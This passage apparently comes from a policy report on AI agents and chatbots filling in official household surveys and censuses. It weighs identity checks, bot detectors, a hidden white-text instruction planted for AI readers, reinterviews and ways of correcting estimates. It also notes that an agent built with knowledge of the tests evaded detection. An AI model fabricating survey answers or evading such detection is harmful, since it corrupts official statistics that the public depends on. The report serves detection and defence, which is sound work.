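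GAO's list of cut activities includes an online option for students in university halls. This would have been an especially useful test of entry controls, because hundreds of people share one building and a code for the address can't identify which of them is answering. Students are also likely to use AI assistants often.

The Bureau had called for Spanish and Chinese questionnaires too, but the approved version is only in English. People who struggle with English have some of the best reasons to ask a chatbot for help, and the Bureau will learn little from the test about how they answer. Households can respond for themselves only online, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Census Test*, so the Bureau also can't compare web responses with those sent by mail or given over the phone.

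GAO recommended that the Bureau test the missing features before it settles the design of the 2030 census, and the Commerce Department agreed. If the Bureau doesn't test them, its best evidence on responses submitted without a code will date from 2020, before AI agents could fill in a web form.

### How strict a check should be

An agency that adds an identity check has to decide how much doubt it will tolerate. JASON described the choice as a trade-off between counting false forms and losing genuine ones.

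The right balance depends on the harm that each mistake does. Suppose the agency can estimate the probability that a given form is false. It does less harm on average by accepting the form when

probability that the form is false < harm of rejecting a genuine form / (harm of rejecting a genuine form + harm of accepting a false one)

If accepting a false form and rejecting a genuine one are equally harmful, the agency should reject a form only when it is more likely false than genuine. JASON proposed this rule as a starting point for the census. If accepting a false form is 99 times as harmful, the agency should reject any form with more than a 1 percent chance of being false. A bank is closer to the second case, since letting a thief empty an account does far more harm than asking a customer to call back.

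For this reason JASON advised against using the identity services that credit bureaus and similar companies sell. These services suit customers who need to get into their accounts and will put up with questions such as the amount of their last mortgage payment, but someone filling in a census form can just stop answering. People with little credit history, whom the census already tends to miss, would fail the checks most often.

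Suppose 1,000 forms arrive without codes and 20 of them are false. An identity check catches 15 of the false ones but also turns away 10 percent of genuine respondents, or 98 households. The Bureau then counts 887 households when there are really 980. Without the check it would have counted 1,000, which is much closer. The count with the check would be more accurate if enumerators later reached most of the 98, but that costs money too.

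JASON suggested varying the threshold rather than using one for the whole country. It would be more lenient where rejections fell mainly on one group, and stricter at places and times where the data showed signs of organized fraud. A household survey can generally be stricter than a census, because weighting can partly make up for the households it rejects. A false response also does more harm in a survey, because weighting multiplies its effect.

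The number of respondents lost to an identity check is hard to measure. An agency can count the people who start a form and quit at the identity question, but not those who hear that the form is intrusive and never open it. JASON doubted that even a careful test could count the second group.

It also suggested some gentler checks. One was an optional question asking for the last two digits of the respondent's Social Security number, which a stranger would have a 1 in 100 chance of guessing. Others were a phone's location, confirmation from the household's internet provider, a photograph of the front door, and a trusted neighbor who could vouch for the respondent. The photograph has lost most of its usefulness because image generators can now produce one in seconds. The others offer some protection against outsiders. None of the checks would detect an AI agent on a resident's own computer,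 because the agent uses the same internet connection and has access to the same personal details.

### Proof that a person is answering

Panel companies advertise their identity checks. Prolific, for instance, checks identity documents when people join. This makes it harder for one person to open many accounts, which matters a great deal on a paid panel, but it is much weaker evidence of who answers each survey. The Prolific workers who shared their ChatGPT histories with Sehgal and colleagues were real people, and most had used ChatGPT on at least one study.

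Some technology companies want to go further, with a digital credential that proves its holder is a person without revealing a name. Tools for Humanity, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, gives one to people who let a device scan their eyes. Altman therefore has an interest both in the AI agents that make such credentials seem necessary and in a company that supplies them. The technology may still be useful, but an agency should look for evidence from a source with less to gain.

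The main objection to using these credentials in a household survey is that they solve the wrong problem. They stop one operator from posing as a thousand people, but sending one code to each selected address already makes that difficult. A resident could still sign in with the credential, then give an agent the invitation code and let it complete the survey.

A check would have to continue while the person answered, for example through a camera, to establish that no machine was producing the answers. Few people would accept that for a voluntary survey about their jobs. Phone interviews would be more acceptable, but the agencies are trying to do fewer of them.

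## Finding suspect responses

Controls at the point of entry can't stop a selected household from having an AI agent fill in its form, so an agency also has to examine the answers it has accepted. It can start with automated checks on every response, which cost almost nothing, and finish by contacting some households again, which is slow and expensive.

| Check, in the order an agency would run it | Scripted bot | AI agent | AI-assisted response |
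|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates and addresses | Catches mass entry | Catches mass entry | Misses |
| Signs that a program is running the browser | Catches most | Catches many | Misses most |
| Timing, typing and pasting | Catches most | Catches many, if the form asks for typing | Catches pasted text |
| Consistency within the form | Catches most | No longer reliable | No longer reliable |
| Consistency with earlier months | Catches most | Catches agents that know little about the home | Catches little |
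| Government records | Catches most | Catches false facts that are on record | Catches false facts that are on record |
| Patterns across many responses | Catches large numbers | Catches large numbers of similar answers | Catches similar wording |
| Contacting the household again | Catches nearly all | Catches false answers | Catches false answers |

### Duplicates and addresses

A survey website can log each response's internet address, its exact time, and details that the browser sends automatically, such as its version and fonts. JASON estimated from small experiments that two randomly chosen browsers have about a one in a million chance of sending the same details. Two responses that arrive seconds apart from the same internet address with identical browser details probably came from the same computer.

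Matching browser details are much weaker evidence on their own. Among 10,000 responses there are nearly 50 million pairs, so if one pair in a million matched by chance, there would be about 50 such matches. Some matches also have innocent explanations. People who answer at a public library share its internet connection and browsers, though JASON points out that their responses would be spread over the library's opening hours.

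JASON also recommended watching for sudden bursts of duplicate responses, especially late in the collection period, and for responses from homes that the address list records as unoccupied. Comparing the rough location of each internet address with the location of the home could expose a distant operator targeting one city. Staff don't need to set the rules in advance, because they can look for unusual patterns a day or a week after the responses arrive. This approach suits a census, which collects responses for months, better than a monthly survey that has to publish within weeks.

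Open-link surveys have more warning signs to check than household surveys do. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research*, which summarizes guidance from the University of Nottingham, lists email addresses in one repeated format, similar IP addresses, very quick replies to an advertisement and concern about payment. Most of these signs don't apply to a household survey, which has no advertisement and ties each code to one home. An agency should still look for many codes used from one connection, since someone may have collected the letters that contain them. These checks won't detect a resident's AI agent that answers once from the family's own computer.

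### Signs that a program is running the browser

The best-known check of this kind is reCAPTCHA. Its newer version scores each visitor from 0 to 1 based on behavior and past activity, without setting a puzzle. In the Prolific pilot, people averaged 0.98 and AI agents 0.69, according to Gordon.

Whoever runs the survey has to decide which scores are too low. Rilla and colleagues set the cutoff at 0.7 for their main study, and 2.7 percent of participants scored below it. The Prolific pilot used a cutoff of 0.9, which caught 96 percent of the agents but also wrongly flagged 7 percent of the people.

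Rilla and colleagues also hid an instruction on the page, in white text, to use the irrelevant word "hazelnut". Sixteen participants used it, and only two of them had low reCAPTCHA scores. One likely reason is that some of the 16 operated the browser themselves and copied the whole page into a chatbot. If so, the hidden text caught AI-assisted responses that a browser check can't detect.

A statistical agency would have trouble using hidden instructions, because a screen reader might read them aloud to a blind respondent. The respondent could then follow them in good faith and have their answers flagged as suspect.

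### Timing, typing and pasting

Completion time is the easiest paradata to collect and the least informative. A scripted bot may finish a ten-minute form in seconds. A slow response is weak evidence of an AI agent, because people pause too.

Mouse movements are more useful. In the Prolific pilot, people moved the cursor roughly ten times as often as most of the agents and took less direct routes. Gordon warns that researchers have to set new thresholds for each survey, because the number of movements depends on the survey's length and layout. The method also needs a mouse, but many households would scan the code in their letter and answer on a phone.

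Typing can provide stronger evidence, because nobody can type a long answer with a handful of keystrokes. Asher and colleagues relied on this in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, which covers 928 Prolific participants and three studies run between May and July 2025. A small program in the page recorded keystrokes and flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed far too few keys for the length of the answer. The researchers then compared each flagged person's keystrokes with the submitted text by hand, to judge whether that person could have typed it. This check should have cleared anyone who had typed a sentence, cut it and pasted it back elsewhere. Their figure of about 9 percent counts only the cases the check confirmed.

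Other evidence supports the result. The confirmed participants were more than twice as likely as the rest to share a location with another participant, which could mean that one person was answering for several. Their answers to questionnaire scales were also less consistent. They performed up to 1.5 standard deviations better, and a gap that large would put their average above about 93 percent of the others. Screening participants by performance would have kept them and perhaps dropped some honest people.

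The study doesn't show how often the method would wrongly flag an honest typist in a household survey. The best evidence on that comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose typing test flagged none of the 211 people they tested in person. With a pilot of that size, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1.4 percent. In one of the experiments most like a household delegating its form, a person helped the ChatGPT Atlas agent. The typing test caught 63.3 percent of those runs, and adding four more tests raised the figure only to 66.7 percent.

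Mehta, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*, trained a model on how people type, starting with data from 40 participants. They chose this approach because software that examines only the finished text often misses writing that AI has produced or paraphrased. They were studying student work, where an essay takes thousands of keystrokes. A labor force questionnaire would provide much less typing data, since entering "nurse" as a job title takes only five.

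Short answers also have more innocent explanations, since a browser may fill in an address automatically and some people dictate to their phones. Zhang and colleagues designed their test to allow for autocomplete, and an agency would also have to allow for dictation.

### Consistency within the form and with earlier months

Bots that click at random soon give contradictory answers, because some answers limit what others can be. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* suggests comparing a person's age with the number of years they have lived in their home, and looking for impossible figures, such as a height of 33311.

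AI agents have made consistency checks unreliable. Participants in the Prolific pilot rated how much they preferred working in teams, and later said whether it was true that they preferred to work alone. On questions like these, people were consistent 85 percent of the time and the agents ranged from 27 to 91 percent, so at least one agent was more consistent than the people. AI agents make attention checks unreliable too.

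A household survey such as the CPS returns to the same homes, so it can check new responses against earlier ones. If a respondent described a teenage daughter in January and the February web form lists a 35-year-old son instead, the response is suspect. An AI agent with only the survey link and access code would have to invent the family and would probably make such a mistake.

The agency has to limit the comparison to facts that rarely change, such as dates of birth. If Katherine wasn't looking for work in January but is in February, that is the kind of change the survey exists to measure. A rule that treated such changes as suspicious would remove people who had just lost or found a job. Stable facts are also the easiest for a resident to give an AI agent, so this check does little to protect the answers about work.

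### Government records

In the 2020 census, the Census Bureau's quality-control software could compare an interview with government records about the household. For a labor survey, payroll records could confirm reported jobs but not job searches.

A mismatch between one person's survey answers and payroll records proves little, because the records may be several months old and leave out people who are self-employed or paid in cash. JASON advised using records to find systematic fraud statistically, not to validate individuals. If payroll records confirmed 95 percent of the employee jobs that people reported to interviewers but only 85 percent of those reported on the web, the agency would have good reason to investigate its web responses, though it couldn't tell from the records alone which ones were false.

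Records are also weakest for the households that agencies find hardest to reach. When census workers in 2020 had to ask someone such as a neighbor about a home, the Census Bureau lacked reliable records to fill in the residents' characteristics, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Lessons Learned from the 2020 Decennial Census* (2022).

### Patterns across many responses

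Responses that look normal individually can look odd when compared. Software can compare every pair of questionnaires and calculate the share of answers that are identical. This would quickly expose a script like the one that probably answered the British vaping consultation, where nearly all the suspect responses covered the same three questions.

Comparing responses for similarity works less well for a labor force survey, because two retired couples of the same age may give identical answers to almost every question. An agency would have to concentrate on questions with many possible answers, such as hours, pay and job description. Because language models' answers vary less than people's, a large group of households using the same assistant might show up as a cluster, but a few dozen probably wouldn't.

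Response patterns can also indicate that a suspected bot is a person. Leib Litman's team studied MTurk accounts that others had taken for bots, according to the Association for Psychological Science. The account holders answered yes more often than no, as people do when they hope to qualify for more studies. They also guessed a lower height for Mount Everest after seeing a low number. Random clicking would produce neither result. This evidence would be less convincing today because language models learn from human writing and can reproduce some human biases.

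### What a flag is worth

Suppose 10,000 households answer online and 100 of the responses, or 1 percent, are automated. A test that detects 90 percent of automated responses flags 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags 2.4 percent of genuine responses, the rate at which people failed Zhang and colleagues' tests in person, it flags 238 of the 9,900 genuine responses. Of the 328 flagged responses, 73 percent would then come from real people.

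The share of flagged responses that are automated depends heavily on how common automation is. If 10 percent of responses were automated, the same test would flag 900 automated responses and 216 genuine ones. If 0.1 percent were automated, it would flag 9 automated responses and 240 genuine ones.

The table applies the rates Gordon reports from the Prolific pilot to the same 10,000 responses. It leaves out the company's own tool, which flagged every agent and no people.

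| Check | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Automated responses flagged, of 100 | Genuine responses flagged, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% | 94 | 396 |
| reCAPTCHA score | 96% | 7% | 96 | 693 |
| Visual illusions | 100% | 29% | 100 | 2,871 |
| Consistency checks | 30% | 15% | 30 | 1,485 |
| Questions that an AI can answer but most people can't | 47% | 31% | 47 | 3,069 |

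Even mouse tracking, the best of these, flags about four people for every agent. Its 4 percent false-positive rate is based on only five people out of about 125, so the true rate could be twice as high.

Companies that sell detectors sometimes quote precision, the share of flagged responses that are automated or AI-assisted. For its detector of chatbot-written answers, Prolific reports a precision of 98.7 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.6 percent. But precision depends on how common such responses are in the test. If 1 percent of 10,000 responses had chatbot help, the detector would wrongly flag about 59 of the other 9,900. Even if it caught all 100 real cases, its precision would be 63 percent.

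Tax authorities also flag honest people by mistake. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Fraud Detection Filters* criticizes the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, for fraud filters that delayed honest taxpayers' refunds and had false positive rates above 80 percent in some cases in 2018. That figure must be the share of flagged returns that were genuine, because a filter that stopped 80 percent of all honest returns would have held up most of the country's refunds.

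Zhang and colleagues flagged anyone who failed at least one test, which catches more agents than a single test but also wrongly flags more people. Among the people they tested in person, the share flagged rose from zero with the typing test alone to 2.4 percent with all five tests. Flagging only responses that fail two tests catches fewer agents but wrongly flags fewer people. If each of two tests caught 90 percent of agents and wrongly flagged 2.4 percent of people, and their errors were unrelated, requiring a response to fail both would flag 81 percent of agents and about 0.06 percent of people.

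The two tests' mistakes are probably related, however, since a person who uses a screen reader might fail both for the same reason. Flagging only responses that fail both tests can also miss many suspect ones. With the hidden instruction and the reCAPTCHA score as the two tests, this rule would have flagged only 2 of Rilla and colleagues' 16 participants.

### People who are wrongly flagged

Some people are more likely than others to be wrongly flagged. Someone who navigates with a keyboard because of a tremor makes few or no mouse movements, and someone who dictates presses hardly any keys. People who don't read the survey's language well may copy the questions into a translation tool, which looks the same in the paradata as copying them into a chatbot. Rilla and colleagues list translation and help with wording among the innocent uses of language models. In the survey by Zhang, Xu and Alvero,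 the most common reason people gave for using AI was that they needed help expressing their thoughts, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

Removing real respondents whom a test wrongly flags can bias an estimate. Suppose a survey covers 10,000 people in the labor force. The 1,000 who have a disability have an unemployment rate of 10 percent, and the other 9,000 have a rate of 4 percent, so the overall rate is 4.6 percent. If the test wrongly flags 15 percent of the people with a disability and 1 percent of everyone else, it flags 240 people, an overall false-positive rate of 2.4 percent. After the agency deletes them, 9,760 people remain, about 441 of them unemployed, and the estimated unemployment rate falls to 4.5 percent.

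The agency would have lowered the unemployment rate by nearly 0.1 percentage point without removing any automated responses. Its usual weighting wouldn't correct this, because the final adjustment doesn't cover disability. The error is more than half as large as the one in the earlier example, in which AI agents completed 0.5 percent of responses.

Deletion makes more sense when contamination is heavy. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete a survey. On MTurk, where 41 percent failed at least one test, the average rating was 2.33, compared with 0.86 among the people tested in person. When the researchers excluded everyone who had failed, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, and the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant. The case for deletion is much weaker in a household survey where perhaps 1 percent of responses are automated.

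Wrongly accusing respondents can also drive them away. Rilla and colleagues warn that people lose trust in research when screening repeatedly misclassifies them. JASON thought false alarms could sometimes do more harm than undetected fraud, because troublemakers could use them to destroy public confidence in a census. It is therefore better to use a flag to choose which households to contact than to decide which responses to delete.

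### Asking the household again

In a reinterview, a second interviewer contacts the household, asks some of the same questions and compares the answers. Reinterviewing is the strongest check available because it tests whether the answers are true rather than whether they look human. Statistical agencies developed it to catch dishonest interviewers. The 2020 census shows how it works and how it can fail.

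Temporary workers called enumerators visited homes that had not responded. The Census Bureau knew from experience that some would invent the people in a home, which is called curbstoning because they can do it while sitting at the curb. It planned to recheck about 5 percent of eligible cases, chosen in four ways. It picked some at random so that every enumerator would have at least one case checked. It picked others because an enumerator's work differed from that of colleagues, or because staff suspected a particular enumerator. Once it decided that an enumerator was cheating, it selected all of that person's remaining eligible cases.

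A different enumerator then visited the home. Software compared the two interviews and passed those that agreed, and clerks examined the rest. If a clerk found signs of deliberate falsification, a regional office made the final decision.

The Census Bureau completed almost 1.6 million reinterviews. Preliminary figures from the Bureau (2020) suggested that 0.4 percent of census takers may have falsified their work or done it so badly that it had to be redone. The Bureau's *2010 Census Nonresponse Followup Quality Profile* reports that 0.27 percent of census takers, or 1,419 people, falsified their work in the previous census.

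In 2020, the Bureau rechecked the other work of enumerators it suspected of cheating, and only about 13 percent of the completed cases failed. Most of their work therefore seemed usable, which is another reason not to delete everything under suspicion. But the true failure rate may be higher. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *2020 Census Alert* (2020) found that clerks had passed nearly 69,000 reinterviewed cases while recording that they couldn't tell whether the original interview was correct. The Bureau's training guides encouraged them to pass such cases and "move on".

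The inspector general also found that the Bureau did not finish about 355,000, or 18 percent, of the 1.94 million cases it had selected for reinterview. Staff never tried to contact nearly 96,000 of these homes. The unfinished share was higher among the riskiest cases, the 415,000 completed by about 1,400 enumerators who had falsified data, broken the rules or repeatedly performed badly. The Bureau accepted the original answers for 42 percent of those cases without fully rechecking them.

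About 35 percent of the enumerators who had completed a case had no finished reinterview. The Bureau replied that its software had analyzed everyone's work, so if it selected none of an enumerator's cases, nothing had looked unusual. This is less reassuring because the Bureau left more than 170,000 of the reinterviews the software selected unfinished. The software also can't detect fabricated answers that look normal. Only random reinterviews can, and the Bureau turned off random selection for nearly half of the operation.

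The Bureau's 2010 review found more mistakes and falsification in targeted reinterviews than in random ones, and it suggested research on using reinterview resources more efficiently. An agency looking for AI agents needs targeted reinterviews to resolve flagged cases and random ones to find out how many automated responses its tests have missed.

In the example of 10,000 web responses, the agency could phone all 328 flagged households and a random 1,000 of the other 9,672. The test missed 10 automated responses, so the random calls would find one on average. If they found none, the agency could conclude only that the test had probably missed no more than about 29, a rough limit but one measured on its own respondents.

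Flagging suspect responses does little good unless someone follows up. During the 2020 census, software sent supervisors about 6.5 million data-quality alerts, such as when an interview took less than two minutes. The inspector general examined a random sample of 68 alerts. For 65 of them, the notes lacked the enumerator's explanation or any account of what the supervisor had done. One supervisor closed an alert about an enumerator working too far from the home with the words "done from car".

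### Reinterviews in household surveys

The CPS, the survey behind the unemployment rate, already has a reinterview program. In November 2013 the *New York Post* reported that a Census Bureau employee had falsified CPS responses. The inspector general recommended a quality-control process independent of the usual chain of command, and the Bureau began to centralize the reinterviews (Census Bureau, 2015). Central staff now phone the households, because supervisors might be biased when reporting falsification by their own staff (Savage, *Moving from Decentralized to Centralized Reinterview*).

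Agencies could also reinterview people who respond online, but comparing the answers is harder than checking an interviewer. Two honest interviews often disagree because people forget, guess or misunderstand. Suppose the web form says that Katherine hasn't looked for work, but she tells the phone interviewer that she sent an application. An AI agent may have invented the first answer, or her mother may have filled in the form without knowing about the application. The agency would need to measure how often answers change when an interviewer collects them both times, then check whether they change more often when the first response came from the web.

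Savage stresses that reinterviews should happen quickly, while people still remember the first interview. That matters for a survey that asks about one particular week. Many households also won't cooperate twice. In the National Crime Victimization Survey, the Bureau completed 79 percent of planned reinterviews in 2013 and 73 percent in 2016. At 73 percent, about 89 of the 328 flagged households would remain unresolved. The agency shouldn't repeat what the census clerks did with their doubtful cases and record these households as passed.

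The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *The Census Bureau Needs to Improve Its Performance Management Processes* found problems with reinterviews beyond the census, in surveys that the Bureau runs for other agencies. The Bureau had established quality controls for these surveys but didn't consistently follow them. Reinterviews meant to catch AI agents need their own budget and staff, or they will be among the first things cut when a deadline approaches.

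### Privacy law and secret tests

Internet addresses and device details can identify people, so the law limits what an agency may do with them. WU Vienna advises researchers to make sure any check based on internet addresses complies with EU data protection rules. Rilla and colleagues note that the older, checkbox version of reCAPTCHA doesn't comply with those rules by default, though some competing products do. In the United States, a law called Title 13 makes census respondents' names, addresses and phone numbers confidential and restricts the Census Bureau's use of outside companies. A commercial detector that sends paradata to its maker would therefore be difficult to use.

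An agency can avoid some of these problems by running its own checks and recording less. A program in the web page can count keystrokes and pastes without storing what the person typed, and the agency can delete internet addresses after checking for duplicates. It should also tell respondents what it records. Rilla and colleagues think that mentioning detection tools may discourage casual AI use but could also make participants more self-conscious. Nonrespondents to household surveys often worry about privacy already, so the notice could lose more genuine responses than it saves.

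Tests also become less effective after publication. Rilla and colleagues report that by 2025, language models could already solve tests from psychology that a 2024 paper had proposed for telling them apart from people. In Zhang and colleagues' study, only one purpose-built agent escaped detection, and its designer knew every test.

Statistical agencies normally publish their methods so that outsiders can judge the figures, but they can't fully publish a test that has to stay secret, as Prolific's does. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the detection rate, the false-positive rate and the number of responses flagged, and let an independent body examine the test in confidence. In Britain, that could be the Office for Statistics Regulation. Statistical agencies would also have to measure both rates again whenever popular AI agents change.

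Reinterviews need much less secrecy. An agency can announce that it will phone some households and ask the same questions again, because residents who know this have a reason to make sure their first answers are true.

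## Correcting estimates and informing users

An agency that flags suspect responses still has to publish a figure. It can keep the flagged responses, delete them, give them less weight, fill in replacement answers or interview the households again. These choices lead to different estimates, so users need to know which one the agency chose and how much it changed the estimate.

### What to do with flagged responses

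Suppose each of the 10,000 web responses in the earlier example, 100 of which are automated, describes one person in the labor force. The test flags 90 automated responses and 238 genuine ones. The automated responses list 30 percent of people as unemployed, but only 5 of the 100 people they describe actually are, and all 5 live in flagged households. Of the 238 wrongly flagged people, 24 are unemployed. This rate of about 10 percent is high because many of them have a disability or limited English and find it harder to get work. Among the other 9,662 genuine respondents, 421 are unemployed. The true rate is therefore 450 out of 10,000, or 4.50 percent.

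| Treatment of the 328 flagged responses | People counted | Counted as unemployed | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 10,000 | 475 | 4.75% |
| Delete them | 9,672 | 424 | 4.38% |
| Count each as 0.73 of a person | 9,911 | 461 | 4.65% |
| Fill in the average of unflagged responses | 10,000 | 438 | 4.38% |
| Fill in answers from an earlier interview | 10,000 | 449 | 4.49% |
| Interview all the households again | 10,000 | 453 | 4.53% |

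Deleting the flagged responses gives an estimate closer to the true rate than keeping every response does, but only because automation is fairly common in this example. If 20 responses were automated instead of 100, keeping every response would raise the estimated rate by 0.05 percentage point, and deleting the flagged ones would lower it by 0.13.

The 0.73 in the table is the share of flagged responses that are genuine. Sen suggested this kind of weighting for bogus respondents in opt-in panels. It leaves some false answers in the estimate and removes some true ones, so the result falls between the estimates from keeping and from deleting all flagged responses.

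Imputation helps only if the agency knows something about the person. Filling in the average of the unflagged responses gives the same rate as deleting the flagged ones. An earlier interview is a better source, but its answers can be out of date. The table assumes that 25 of the 328 people were unemployed at the earlier interview, compared with 29 now. When unemployment is rising, copying old answers understates the rise.

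Britain's Labour Force Survey already relies on carried-forward answers. According to the ONS, it used them for about one in seven households in its dataset for the last quarter of 2025.

Interviewing the households again gives the most accurate estimate, except where another treatment's errors happen to cancel out. The remaining error comes from the 10 automated responses that the test missed. But if only 73 percent of households cooperate, as in the crime survey's 2016 reinterviews, 89 households stay unresolved. The estimate would then be 4.49 percent if the agency deleted their responses and 4.59 percent if it kept them, assuming that the households it reached were typical.

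An agency should choose its treatment before it sees the results. Otherwise its staff would in effect be choosing between an unemployment rate of 4.4 percent and one of 4.8 percent, and outsiders could not be sure why they picked one. When the agency starts deleting responses, the published rate in this example would fall by 0.37 point with no change in the economy, so the agency would have to recalculate earlier months or publish both versions for a while.

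### Publishing a range

The table assumes that the agency knows which responses are automated, which it never does for certain. It can instead publish the rates that are compatible with what it does know. If it keeps every response, the rate among people is

human rate = (rate with all responses kept − automated share × automated rate) / (1 − automated share)

The test flagged 3.28 percent of responses. Its false-positive rate of 2.4 percent comes from a pilot in which 5 of 211 people failed, so the true false-positive rate could be from about 0.8 to 5.4 percent. The automated share of responses could then be from zero to 2.8 percent. If the automated responses report between 0 and 30 percent unemployment, the unemployment rate among human respondents is between 4.0 and 4.9 percent, a range too wide to be useful for monthly decisions.

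A pilot of 3,000 people with the same failure rate would narrow the range to between 4.3 and 4.8 percent. Reinterviews could then show the rate reported in the automated responses. If that rate were 30 percent, the range would shrink to 4.3 to 4.7 percent. The agency should print this range beside the usual margin of error, as a separate figure.

ONS has published a similar analysis of a different fault. In May 2026 a mistake in its systems moved too many telephone interviewers from the Labour Force Survey to the survey that will replace it. The old survey lost about 1,200 household interviews, or 19 percent of those in its second to fifth rounds. Benford (2026) told users about the mistake in *Learning from an operational issue temporarily impacting LFS data*, a month before the first affected figures came out, and warned that the extra filled-in answers would probably make measured changes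 smaller.

ONS then estimated the effect on the unemployment rate in two ways. First, it replaced some respondents' answers in three earlier periods with their previous ones, repeating this 10,000 times with different respondents. The average effect was between zero and −0.03 percentage point. Second, it removed about 4,000 filled-in cases from the affected data and recalculated the weights, which lowered the rate from 4.87 to 4.76 percent.

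The second effect is several times larger than the first, and ONS published both. ONS couldn't identify exactly which households the mistake had affected, so it removed cases at random from a likely group. An agency with flagged web responses would know which ones to remove and could publish the rate with and without them every month.

### Why reweighting can't repair false answers

If an automated response gives the resident's true age and sex but a false answer about work, weighting leaves the false answer in the estimate. If the agency deletes the response, weighting can compensate for having fewer people in that age group, but this assumes that the remaining respondents are like those whose responses were deleted.

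Matching the weights to payroll records seems like a better way to correct the estimates because the records cover employment directly. Suppose a survey of 1,000 adults should find 600 employees, 30 unemployed people and 370 who are neither working nor looking for work. If AI agents report 10 of the employees as unemployed, the survey finds 590 employees and 40 unemployed people, and the estimated unemployment rate is 6.3 percent instead of 4.8 percent.

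Statisticians then raise the employees' weights until they add up to the 600 in the payroll records, and lower everyone else's to keep the total at 1,000. The estimate is now 39 unemployed people, an unemployment rate of 6.1 percent. The number of employees is correct, but most of the error in unemployment remains, and the adjustment has wrongly lowered the weights of real people outside the labor force.

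### Outside checks

Payroll records are still the best available check on employment. They are most useful when statisticians link them to individual survey responses, because totals can differ for legitimate reasons, such as different definitions of an employee. McKeown and Ayoubkhani give this as one reason their estimate of nonresponse bias was smaller than some earlier ones, including one by the Resolution Foundation, a British think tank. ONS can't yet make this comparison for Northern Ireland, where the linkage isn't fully in place. Payroll records also leave out the self-employed.

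A gap between survey and payroll figures doesn't show what caused it. EconoTimes' *UK Survey Improvements Likely Raised Employment Growth Estimates Temporarily* (2026) reports that the Labour Force Survey found 314,000 more employees than a year earlier, while the payroll count fell by 92,000. The difference, 406,000, is about 1.4 percent of all employees. ONS attributes it partly to improvements in the survey, which probably raised the survey's growth estimate temporarily. Automated answers for 0.5 percent of workers would be hard to detect in a gap that size.

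Employer surveys offer a second check, but they count jobs, so they don't cover people without one. They also have response problems. Johnson (2026), in *Threats to Headline Economic Statistics*, puts the response rate of the main US employer survey at about 40 percent, well below that of the CPS.

Statisticians can also compare one household survey with another. In July 2025, ONS launched a crossover study comparing results from its old interviewer-led survey and the online-first replacement. ONS had not reported the findings by April 2026, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Labour Force Survey Transformation* (2026). Like the parallel survey planned for the CPS, the study can't separate the effects of AI agents from those of differences in question wording.

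*Bridging Data Gaps* (Sawyer, 2025) describes a Census Bureau method that uses machine learning to apply data from a detailed survey with fewer respondents to a broader survey, which allows estimates for smaller areas. An agency could use a similar model to predict, from interviews elsewhere, what web respondents in a county should report, and investigate counties where the web answers are far from the prediction. However, if the detailed survey contains automated responses, the model will spread their effect to places where every respondent was genuine.

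Many official statistics have no outside record to check against. Johnson reports that Ron Jarmin, the Census Bureau's deputy director, gives the example of whether someone is looking for work.

### When Britain withheld its unemployment figures

The closest precedent for withholding a damaged official figure comes from the UK Labour Force Survey, where the cause was low response rather than bots. The households that still responded also did not represent the population well. According to OSR, ONS made the problem worse in July 2023 by ending a temporary increase in the sample.

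ONS had already tried to correct the survey by using payroll data to produce new population weights in July 2021, which it updated in June 2022. By late 2023, users were telling OSR that the weighting had itself added uncertainty. Uhlig's *Labour force survey 'collapsed to only five individuals' ONS internal emails reveal* quotes an October 2023 email in which a deputy director wrote that the sample for one industry had fallen to five people. The deputy director saw "little and falling merit" in keeping the survey.

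ONS suspended the survey's estimates that month and published substitutes on 24 October. It used administrative records to update the last survey figures it was prepared to use, applying the growth in payroll numbers to employment and the growth in claims for unemployment-related benefits to unemployment.

Benefit claims are a weak substitute for survey estimates of unemployment, because many people looking for work don't claim and some claimants have jobs. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. In *We don't know how many people are unemployed*, the Labour politician Curtis (2026) complains that the official unemployment rate fell to 4.6 percent in November 2026 while the number of claimants rose.

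Ed Humpherson, head of the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), reviewed the substitutes and told ONS not to bring back the Labour Force Survey as accredited official statistics, the UK's highest quality label, until OSR had checked it again. According to *How ONS is improving the Labour Force Survey* (McKeown, 2024), the survey returned on 5 February 2024 with weights based on newer population information. The new weights corrected the size of each population group but couldn't supply answers from households that had not responded. ONS still advises caution about the figures for mid-2023 and all of 2024.

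In April 2026 the regulator, OSR, found that ONS had fully met 4 of the 12 recommendations it made the year before and partly met the other 8. The sample had grown enough to give more precise national estimates but was still too small for detailed regional ones. ONS had also not yet published its analysis of how moving to the new survey would change the figures.

In August 2026, ONS proposed to drop the label "in development" from the survey's figures and call them official statistics again. McKeown and Woolford (2026) explain in *Designation of Labour Force Survey and Annual Population Survey outputs* that ONS will seek accreditation for the new survey instead of the old one. The regulator responded by cancelling the old survey's accreditation, which had been suspended. Humpherson writes in *Ed Humpherson to Liz McKeown and Jennet Woolford* that the cancellation does not reflect concern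 about quality.

His list of figures affected by the one damaged survey covers 20 sets of statistics from eight government bodies, on subjects that include smoking, personal well-being and the Welsh language. Payroll records couldn't replace the survey for any of those three subjects. The regulator treated regional household income separately because the survey is only one of several sources for it, which is a good argument for building important figures from more than one source.

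The replacement survey is not ready either. *The road ahead for the Transformed Labour Force Survey* (McKeown and Lambert, 2026) sets out plans for a full assessment in July 2027 and, if the evidence supports it, a switch in November 2027, more than four years after the suspension.

The response rates that ONS published every quarter gave years of warning about low response, but automated responses would push the response rate up. An agency would therefore need a rule, written in advance, for when to withhold a figure. It could, for example, withhold a monthly figure when the range from the sensitivity analysis is wider than the smallest monthly change the survey is designed to detect.

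Withholding estimates would be harder in the United States. Johnson explains that a federal directive requires agencies to publish the main economic indicators on dates set in advance, to prevent political manipulation. An agency that held back the unemployment rate shortly before an election would have to prove that its reason was statistical. Having published a rule on when to withhold estimates a year earlier would help a great deal.

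### What users should be told

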